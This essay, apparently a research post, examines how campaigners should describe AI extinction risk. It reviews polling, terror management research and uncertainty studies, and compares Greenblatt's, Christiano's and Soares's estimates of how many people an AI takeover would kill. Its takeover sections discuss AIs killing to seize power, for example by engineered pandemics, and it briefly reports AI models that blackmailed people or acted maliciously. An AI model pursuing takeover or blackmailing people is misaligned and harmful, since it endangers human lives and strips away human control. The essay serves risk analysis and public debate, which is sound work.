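Another answer is that campaigners need people to keep trusting them. They will probably have to repeat their warnings for years, and an overstatement that helps once can count against them later. They also need allies who can support them without pretending to agree. Raemon asked people who share the fear not to distance themselves from the book over unimportant details. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Nesov replied that small errors add up, so people should keep track of them even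 when each seems trivial. He was willing to back a cause while disputing some of its claims, but complained that the title made this awkward, because recommending the book seems to affirm that everyone dies. He prefers to abbreviate only the first half of the title.

The most practical answer is that the number of deaths can affect decisions, depending on what a person cares about. Suppose someone judges how bad a takeover would be by

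L = w × d + (1 − w) × f

where d is the share of living people who die, f is the share of humanity's long-run future that is lost, and w is the weight the person gives to people alive today. Assume that a takeover destroys the whole long-run future, so f = 1. For someone who cares almost entirely about that future, with w = 0.01, raising d from 25% to 90% raises L only from 0.9925 to 0.999. For someone who cares mostly about living people, with w = 0.9, the same change raises L from 0.325 to 0.91, which makes the takeover almost three times as bad. Greenblatt makes the point without the arithmetic. The question hardly matters to Soares and Yudkowsky, who care most about the long run, but it could be decisive for other people, and most members of the public are probably closer to the second case.

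The death toll of a takeover matters most to people who expect to gain from going ahead with advanced AI. One critic of MIRI opposed a pause partly out of concern for people alive now, most of whom would probably die without the large fall in mortality that advanced AI might bring. Someone who reasons this way needs to know how many people a takeover would kill in order to compare those deaths with the ones advanced AI might prevent.

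The choice of remedy can also depend on the outcome. A rogue AI might release a pandemic during a failed attempt to take power, and Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce such deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. Stockpiling vaccines might be one. A listener who believes that every takeover ends in extinction might see little point in a stockpile, while one who has heard only about mass death might think it solved the problem. But AI systems could still take permanent control of a healthy population.

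### What odds leave out

Giving the odds of death can also mislead people about the futures in which humans survive. When Christiano suggested saying that misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, another commenter worried that this was not alarming enough. Christiano had explained that an AI might spare humans out of a trace of kindness, so readers could imagine that everyone would live a long and happy life in the other half of the futures. They might then prefer the gamble to holding AI back and dying of old age. Christiano replied that he had mentioned the loss of control in the same sentence. That helps, but listeners also have to understand why losing control would be bad.

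Soares finds it weird when someone says that the technology they are building has a 25% chance of killing everyone but doesn't add that the world would be better off if everybody, including them, were stopped. A percentage alone can sound as though the speaker has decided to accept the risk, so those who think no one should accept it need to say that too.

Nesov himself gives a reason to keep the warning about extinction. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about whether disempowerment would be, and some doubt that it can be avoided even in a good future. He notes that many people already feel disempowered and are all right. One commenter on his work thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would, so worried only about doom. Another found it absurd to group everyone's violent death with a future in which humans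 keep the solar system and AIs take the other galaxies, though Nesov reads Bostrom's definition as covering both. Nesov therefore calls extinction "a good fence to maintain". A campaigner who warns of takeover has an easier prediction to defend, but has to persuade people that the outcome would be bad.

The fence is most useful to people who think extinction is the most likely result. Greenblatt and Christiano would mislead their listeners if they spoke as though extinction were the only possible result. They can still warn of extinction and state the odds they give it. Most people would probably think a one-in-four chance that a takeover would kill everyone is reason enough to prevent a takeover.

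## The case for starting with harms people already see

Human extinction and AI takeover have never happened, but job losses and the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots are already in the news. Two groups would start with these present harms when warning about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could kill everyone, but think telling the public so does not get people to act. Other critics think talk of extinction is mistaken or does harm of its own. Someone can hold the first view without the second, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

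### Three psychological barriers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens on issues that voters don't rank as important. Around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, but the about 10,000 people surveyed in five countries in 2025 considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three features of human psychology explain why extinction warnings haven't made AI a higher priority.

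According to terror management theory, reminders of our own death make us anxious, and we protect ourselves by clinging to our existing beliefs and dismissing whatever reminded us. If the theory is right, a line like "everyone dies" would get people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning.

People also have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 4 times as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after five. Someone who expected it to grow by the same amount every year as it did in the first would guess 16. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, progress could be exponential too, and an accurate forecast would feel absurd.

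The third is that people engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give audiences something to picture, but they also make the danger look like fiction.

The research showing that people underestimate exponential growth is the most solid of the three. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975 and a more recent finding that the bias affects even highly educated people who know about it. But the bias explains why people doubt that superintelligence is close, which is different from doubting that it would be dangerous. The same bias should also lead people to underestimate future job losses, one of the themes that the paper recommends.

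The claim about reference points relies on memory experiments, which found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. But people may remember a message without acting on it, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

### Do reminders of death put people off?

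Terror management theory has a large literature, but its main finding has replicated poorly in recent studies. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral. After a distracting task, they all rate an essay that praises or criticises their country, and those who wrote about death are expected to defend the country more strongly. Researchers in the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* project tested this in many laboratories, with and without advice from the original experimenters, and found "little to no support" for it. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported further failures. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* also reported failures, in one experiment on 101 people in Norway and another on 784 in the United States.

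The theory still has some support. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of at least 643 studies, concluded that some of the effects are real but that many individual results may be spurious. It advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that reminders of death explain about 3% of the differences in people's responses (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed a more basic step in the theory, that writing about death brings more death-related words to mind, especially straight afterwards. About 3,400 people in 22 laboratories wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and many then completed fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee".

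These studies mostly don't test how people react while consciously thinking about death, which is the reaction that matters here. The theory predicts a different defence in that case. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the examples of turning off a report about death tolls and telling yourself that you aren't in a high-risk group. Trippenbach and colleagues expect something similar, and the failed replications of patriotic essay-rating don't rule it out. With extinction there is no low-risk group, but a listener can still dismiss the whole idea as science fiction.

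*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the paper, which lists it among the films that mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not remote from viewers' experience, because they knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This reasonably defends the claim about reference points but weakens the claim about death, because a nuclear war reminds people of death at least as much as a rogue AI does. The paper's best example of public engagement with AI also involves a death. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine.

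If people lack something to compare an AI takeover with, speakers could try to offer a comparison. In focus groups from the same research, some participants who feared for their jobs described AI as part of a wider loss of control over their lives, and many people surveyed saw technological change as something that happens to them. That experience is far milder than humanity permanently losing control of its future, but a warning about disempowerment could build on it in a way that a warning about extinction could not.

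Events have since complicated the claim that extinction warnings don't engage people. Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 had more than 110 million views within days, Axios reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for his colleagues on AI's dangers. But Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. Axios also noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction to the post was caused by the word "extinction".

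### From chatbots to superintelligence

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over everyday harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same institutions against catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting cause. They call this path plausible but not automatic, and admit that a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, which might satisfy the public without building anything useful against catastrophic risks.

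Soares's objection that remedies for lesser harms don't address superintelligence applies here. A test designed to protect children would check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but not whether the system can copy itself or resist being shut down. An agency with the power to block a release could add those checks later, but only if someone persuaded it that they mattered, so the campaign would still have to make the argument it had put off. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent harms, yet it quotes a remark that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", which better rules about who uses AI, and for what, don't settle.

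Job losses are an early part of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a campaigner who fears that future is already talking about the danger when they talk about jobs. Someone who fears that a superintelligence will seize power can also start with jobs, but would then need to explain a different danger.

Talking only about present harms can also be dishonest. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about children is recruiting supporters for a purpose they haven't been told about. Soares thinks listeners notice this sort of evasion, but it would be deceptive even if they didn't. Campaigners can still start with present harms if they go on to state their main worry. For example, they can describe a chatbot that harmed a teenager, explain that its makers couldn't reliably control it, and then say they fear the same failure in a much more powerful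 system. The objection doesn't apply to people who think present harms are the main worry.

### The charge of distraction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allowed that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably cause extinction, but thought it too unlikely to be a global priority. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in choosing what to pay attention to. Rules designed for a distant danger might also get in the way of dealing with present ones. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could make it harder for outsiders to inspect them and easier for a few companies to dominate.

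Some people who favor starting with visible harms argue that concentrating on extinction may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. The claim that the reverse doesn't happen is doubtful, because time and money are limited and work on either problem can take them from the other. The concern about neglecting known harms is partly about public attention, and survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found little sign that focusing on extinction draws attention away from those harms. It is harder to test whether legislators' attention works the same way.

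Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a tiny probability. But someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 1% doesn't need to assume an infinite loss, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is about the probability, which the comparison with Pascal doesn't settle.

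They think it so low because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep alive the plants that produce our oxygen. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate mining, shipping and manufacturing, and each step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover, since an AI that needs human workers could still control them. Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. Axios noted that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged today's systems unable to cause humanity to lose control, but the same article pointed to recent AI agents that had acted maliciously on their own.

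Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, criticised the 2023 statement, saying that people who call AI an extinction risk should explain how the extinction would happen. A scientist at the research organisation RAND tried to do this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and found it hard, but not impossible, to describe how a hostile AI could kill everyone. People can sometimes predict that a stronger opponent will win without predicting its moves, but a warning that AI "will be cleverer than us" gives a listener little to check. Someone who warns of disempowerment has less to explain, because they don't need to show how AI would kill the survivors.

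### What AI researchers worry about

Critics of extinction talk can point to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked an open question about their single greatest worry, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 1.0% disempowerment. Those last three groups would total about 8% even if they didn't overlap. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group was worried about control.

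The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began it, but the answers analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 researchers invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes this criticism while defending its own 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers, or 15% of those contacted. The median respondent to that survey gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and so did the median respondent among those who had hardly thought about the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

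Both results can be right, because people can worry more about one risk and still take another seriously. The first survey suggests that extinction is not researchers' chief concern, while the second suggests that they don't dismiss it. Neither survey distinguishes researchers who expect everyone to die from those who expect people to survive but lose control, and both predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

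### Who benefits from talk of doom?

Some critics also suspect that extinction warnings serve the companies that build AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in 1953 and decided to cast doubt on the evidence of harm. AI executives, he argues, instead talk up future harm, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only they can manage the technology. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

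Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes countries race to build it. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages us to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry has imposed.

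The companies do have a financial interest in warning about extinction. When Hubinger backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took his post for marketing. But a company can profit from a warning that is true. Von der Leyen's speech shows that a politician can combine talk of extinction with weak rules, but it doesn't show that one led to the other. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy together. The idea of a shared strategy also fits badly with the people involved. Coxon had left Anthropic and accused executives of playing down their fears in public, while Agüera y Arcas, who argued against making extinction a priority, is a vice president at Google.

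In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Coxon's message and thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. But he defends Coxon against smears and welcomes what Coxon revealed about the beliefs of people inside the companies.

### The Center for AI Safety's advice

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement, now recommends a mixture of approaches. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* tells speakers to begin with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, before they bring up existential risk. They should point to real incidents, including deepfake fraud and AI models that blackmailed people, and then explain that future systems will be far more capable. It also tells them to listen first, admit uncertainty and offer some hope, for instance by mentioning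 that voters can write to their representatives. This is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues want, except that the speaker raises the extreme risk in the same conversation.

Its advice on wording is less careful. To avoid jargon, it suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". "Human extinction" is clear but leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control, and "worst-case outcomes" is vague. The guide also treats worries about unemployment as worries about "human disempowerment", though a person who loses a job and finds another has not permanently lost control. Its own two-sentence summary avoids these problems, saying that many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is "a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do".

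## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

People who hear that humans may lose control of AI are likely to ask what would happen to us afterwards. Greenblatt, Soares and Christiano have all tried to answer, assuming that AI systems have already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt and Soares both think everyone would die if the AIs in charge cared nothing about humans and nobody else gave them a reason to spare us. They disagree about how likely the AIs are to care so little.

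### Three ways for people to die

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes three ways a takeover could kill large numbers of people. The AIs might kill to win power or to keep it. Their industry might make the Earth unlivable. Or they might actively want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing.

An AI only a little stronger than humanity has the most reason to kill for power, because people could still fire missiles at it, sabotage it or build a rival. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes expected such an AI to engineer a deadly virus as soon as it had enough robots to replace human workers. A far stronger AI could leave people alive at little risk to itself. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that one would gain from starting a pandemic. Greenblatt guesses that, setting aside the cases where industry kills everyone, the struggle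 for power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

He takes some comfort from human coups, which he finds surprisingly bloodless, often because plotters do better when they avoid killing. Commenters pointed out that plotters want a population to rule and have to worry about foreign sanctions, while an AI with its own robots doesn't need subjects or customers. But Greenblatt also argues that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, which an AI that is steadily gaining power anyway has little reason to risk. His example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, in which the AIs kill people at the end. Greenblatt thinks the killing made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects by then, and would have hurt those prospects if it had come sooner.

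After a takeover, AIs might build factories, power plants and spacecraft as fast as they could, boiling the oceans or stripping the living world for energy and materials. This would kill people as a side effect, much as clearing a forest kills animals. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that it would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

He thinks an active wish to kill people is less likely. An AI's training data is full of information about humans, so it might end up with odd preferences about us and alter people until they were no longer the same people. It might also harm people to carry out a threat against some other power that cared about them. But he expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would settle on ones less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. He puts the chance of many deaths from such motives at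 8%, and of extinction at 4%.

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, so

expected share of humanity killed = 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

The result is an average over very different futures. Everyone dies in a quarter of them, and in the rest the death toll could range from almost nobody to most of the population.

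In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If the 25% covers only industrial expansion, his total for extinction would now be about a third.

### The price of sparing humanity

Greenblatt's figures would be much higher if keeping people alive required the AIs to give up a lot. He expects keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that waits mainly loses distant galaxies, which the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. If they moved out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything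 the AIs could eventually own. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimated it at between a billionth and a trillionth.

The share of its resources an AI would need to spare people depends on what it preserves. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take more, and leaving the Earth as it is would take even more, though probably still less than a billionth. So a person who "survives" in Greenblatt's estimates may be living in a bunker on a ruined planet. He counts people who exist only as unwanted digital copies as dead.

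Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on many things that matter little to them, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly messy preferences might well spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping us alive.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because doing so would take little of its resources. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use a much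 larger fraction. The Earth makes up 0.2% of the solar system's mass outside the Sun, so they imagine asking someone with $50 billion for $100 million to make sure that every house on Earth contains a prime number of stones.

The 0.2% figure makes sparing the Earth look like a large sacrifice because it leaves out the rest of the universe, though Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the Earth would still be the most convenient planet to use up first. The comparison with Arnault has a different weakness, because refusing to give a stranger $77 isn't the same as killing the stranger to save $77, which most people would never do. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks that even people who judge everything by its consequences probably wouldn't kill aliens for their resources if sparing them meant giving up so little. Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to share this reluctance to kill, so the disagreement is about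 what AIs would care about, and calculating how little they would lose by sparing us does little to resolve it.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought he was confusing a slight preference with a willingness to spend a slight share of one's wealth. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. They just buy peaches. And a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars in it. Let V be the value an AI places on everything it could reach, c the fraction of this that sparing us would cost, and h the value it places on our survival. It spares us only if

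h > c × V

If c is a billionth and V is a trillion units, h has to be above 1,000, and in a universe ten times richer it has to be above 10,000. So if h is a fixed amount, a vast universe makes our survival less likely, even though c is small. If the AI instead sets aside a fixed share of its resources for us, the size of the universe makes no difference. Greenblatt replied that he had meant this second kind of caring, which he finds natural because people often behave that way. The commenter thought it was a poor fit for AIs that learn by trial and reward.

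### Impatience, rivalry and error

An AI that did care in the right way might still let people die if it were impatient, because a month's delay could mean losing far more than a billionth of what it wanted. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make a deal with humans.

Several AIs might also be racing one another for territory, and any that slowed down for our sake would lose much of its share. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A lead of a few days would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group but could be decisive for one of them. Soares, who is more pessimistic overall, doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He expects the winner to kill us anyway.

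The AI might also never get round to sparing humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on a tiny priority that needs few resources and is unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better.

He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that one of these problems would keep that motive from being enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or roughly 70%. He then makes small adjustments for AIs that care about us a good deal and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, and arrives at the 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

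Most of this depends on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. Another reader accepted the outline of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, slight motives would protect people in only 12% of takeovers.

### Would an AI care about us at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives three reasons why an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity might kill everyone. It could use the energy in living things. It could also use up the Sun, and the Earth would then freeze without the AI touching anybody. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could be a serious rival, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take us apart than to watch us forever.

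Christiano answered that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. These replies hold for an AI that has already secured its position, but are less reassuring about a weaker one that is still fighting. Christiano thinks weak AIs might kill very many people because they had no other way to be sure of winning.

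Soares says that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, once it is fully capable and has reflected on its values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", though his post doesn't try to prove that an AI would be indifferent. Christiano thinks Soares is wildly overconfident about how such a mind would work. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about people, for good or ill, because they built it, dealt with it and once had power over it. He could imagine lowering the odds of this to 50%, but not to 10%. He estimated that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. On another occasion he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, which also implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most humans.

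Richards and colleagues argued that AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no AI would kill the people running its power plants, but they expect it to replace them with machines, as people replaced horses with cars. They think the machines would be cheaper and couldn't decide to switch the AI off. A human body uses at least 100 watts, and they think it would be very strange if keeping a person alive were the most productive use of that power.

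Some people hope that an AI would keep us as pets, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that liked having something human-shaped around would probably find that it could make something it liked better than us. They point out that our ancestors found wolves unpleasant to live with and bred dogs, which suited them better. If a company could now make a synthetic dog that was just as affectionate but never fell ill or vomited on the sofa, Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't bet on ordinary dogs being popular in a hundred years.

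In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to an AI that wants to protect us. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI might likewise preserve humanity but change it. One that cared about people "getting what they want" could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. An AI might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways to care about us slightly, and say that very few would turn out well.

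That argument gives more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt human survival. Most of their examples leave some humans alive, at least for a while, though often in a condition that nobody would choose. The fate of wolves is also closer to disempowerment than to extinction. People bred dogs, but wild wolves still exist, on a fraction of the land they once had and largely because people now let them. And caring about others doesn't always mean wanting them around. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might have no wish to create humans if there weren't any, but still respect the boundaries of any beings it came across, including the humans already here.

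### Buyers for humanity

Much of Greenblatt's hope for survivors depends on trade. He thinks some other power might offer an AI something in return for keeping us alive. That power could be an alien civilisation that the AI expected to meet, or a distant one that it would never meet but could still bargain with, because each side could work out what the other would do in return (acausal trade). Restating his view in the comments, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans for our own sake to keep us alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody was offering more for some other outcome.

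If the two were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, which is close to Greenblatt's original 85%. He accepts that they are correlated, so the figure on his assumptions would be lower. Without trade, the chance is only 35%. Most of the protection he expects from slight motives therefore depends on beings that may not exist. This would probably surprise someone who had heard only that AI might spare us because doing so would take few resources.

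Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But in his experience, people who ask why an AI would kill us are wondering why it wouldn't leave us alone, and they haven't thought of alien zoos. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes added that the buyers might not want what we want, and that some might pay more for a frozen copy of humanity than for a living one. An AI that didn't know which buyers existed might prefer to keep scans, because it could sell them to more kinds of buyer. The commenter put the chance that trade would save us from something like death below 50%, and personally thought it was far lower.

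### Few deaths or nearly everyone's

Greenblatt's estimate assigns substantial probability to takeovers that kill some of humanity but not all. A critic of his notes argued in 2026 that such outcomes are unlikely, and that superintelligence will probably kill either relatively few people or everyone.

One reason a takeover might kill everyone is that people would fight back. If an AI were about to boil the oceans, humans would resist desperately, and either they would stop it before it had a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to disempower them without killing them, which might take more effort, but too little to mind the billions of deaths that followed.

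Defences also tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if hospitals are overwhelmed. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but they will be massacred if the army loses. Humanity would depend on its armies, hospitals, power grids and factories to defend itself against a superintelligence. Without them, it would be much more vulnerable to an engineered plague or to robots that build more robots.

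The critic also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the people. Likewise, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. The ability to kill can also overshoot quickly. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people had enough weapons to destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over.

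The comparison is vivid but imperfect, because passengers all hit the ground together, while people live on every continent and would not face everything at once. Some disasters do stop partway, as the Black Death did after killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe. The argument about resistance is better, but it applies mainly while people can still resist. An AI that already controlled every army could move the survivors into shelters before it began on the oceans.

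Finally, the critic questions how much it matters what an AI would give up by sparing us. When today's AI models defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or openly malicious persona, and they show no sign of having weighed what they might lose. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

The critic gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover every future with superintelligence, whether or not it takes over. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89% of people to die. That follows if a takeover never falls into the 63%, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

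(29% × 1 + 8% × 0.5) / (29% + 8%) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

On these assumptions, about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a zoo, where a few humans live on in captivity. The other 22% or so end somewhere between that and nearly everybody surviving, and no takeover leaves nearly everybody alive. So the critic's sharp division is mostly between futures with a takeover and futures without one. Greenblatt differs mainly in thinking that AIs could take over without killing many people. The 29% includes the zoo futures, so it isn't the chance of extinction alone.

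### Personal guesses

None of these percentages is based on data, because nobody has seen an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. Christiano has said that his percentages deserve about half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% on another. One commenter on Soares's post first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to about a third by the end of a short exchange and later to around 20%. Soares wrote there that he was not arguing "with high confidence" against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

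The estimates are also for somewhat different outcomes. Christiano's one in two is for billions of deaths, so it is compatible with Greenblatt's one in four for extinction. The people who made the estimates mostly read the same forums and answer one another's arguments, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached their estimates independently.

The people most worried about AI think a takeover would be a disaster, but their estimates of the chance that it would kill everyone run from about a quarter to near-certainty. A speaker who said that they expect a takeover to leave no survivors, or that they expect most of us to live, would be misreporting several of them.

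## Does admitting uncertainty cost the speaker trust?

Anyone who reports these estimates honestly has to admit a lot of doubt. Campaigners may fear that listeners will mistake the doubt for ignorance and stop trusting them. Psychologists have tested whether this happens with other subjects, from unemployment figures to hurricanes, and in most of their experiments admitting uncertainty caused little or no loss of trust in the speaker. Many of the exceptions involve experts who disagree, as they usually do about AI.

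In a typical experiment, two groups read the same short text, except that one version admits some uncertainty, and then everyone rates how trustworthy the source is. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 such studies and found no overall effect. In 23 of them, admitting uncertainty had no clear effect on trust. The average could still be near zero because admitting uncertainty raises trust in some settings and lowers it in others. The researchers compared subgroups of studies and found no such pattern, though with only 28 studies they could have missed it.

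Many of the experiments also had flaws. The comparison text should have expressed no doubt, but in 18 of the 28 experiments it contained words such as "about" or "maybe", according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a magazine's account of the analysis. When both groups read some doubt, its effect is harder to detect. Dries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the seven studies without major flaws and again found no effect.

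According to Reporterzy.info, 27 of the 28 experiments used made-up texts, and almost all measured trust straight after people had read them. Readers may shrug off a caveat from an invented official they will never hear from again, so the findings may not apply to a campaigner who hedges every week for years. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary for health officials, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) say they know of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust.

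### Doubtful figures and disputes between experts

Earlier findings looked contradictory partly because researchers had used the word "uncertainty" for several kinds of doubt. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 48 papers, covering 68 experiments and nearly 39,000 people, by the kind of uncertainty in the message. The table below counts the papers in which admitting uncertainty made people less likely overall to believe the message, find it credible or follow its advice, and the papers in which it made them more likely to. It leaves out results that showed no effect or depended on the reader, and some papers appear in more than one row.

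| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Papers showing harm | Papers showing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert disagreement | Some scientists dispute the finding | 17 | 0 |
| Gaps in knowledge | More research is needed | 7 | 6 |
| Error ranges and probabilities | 7–15 cm, or a 65% chance | 0 | 7 |
| Knowledge may change | This is the best information we have at present | 1 | 2 |

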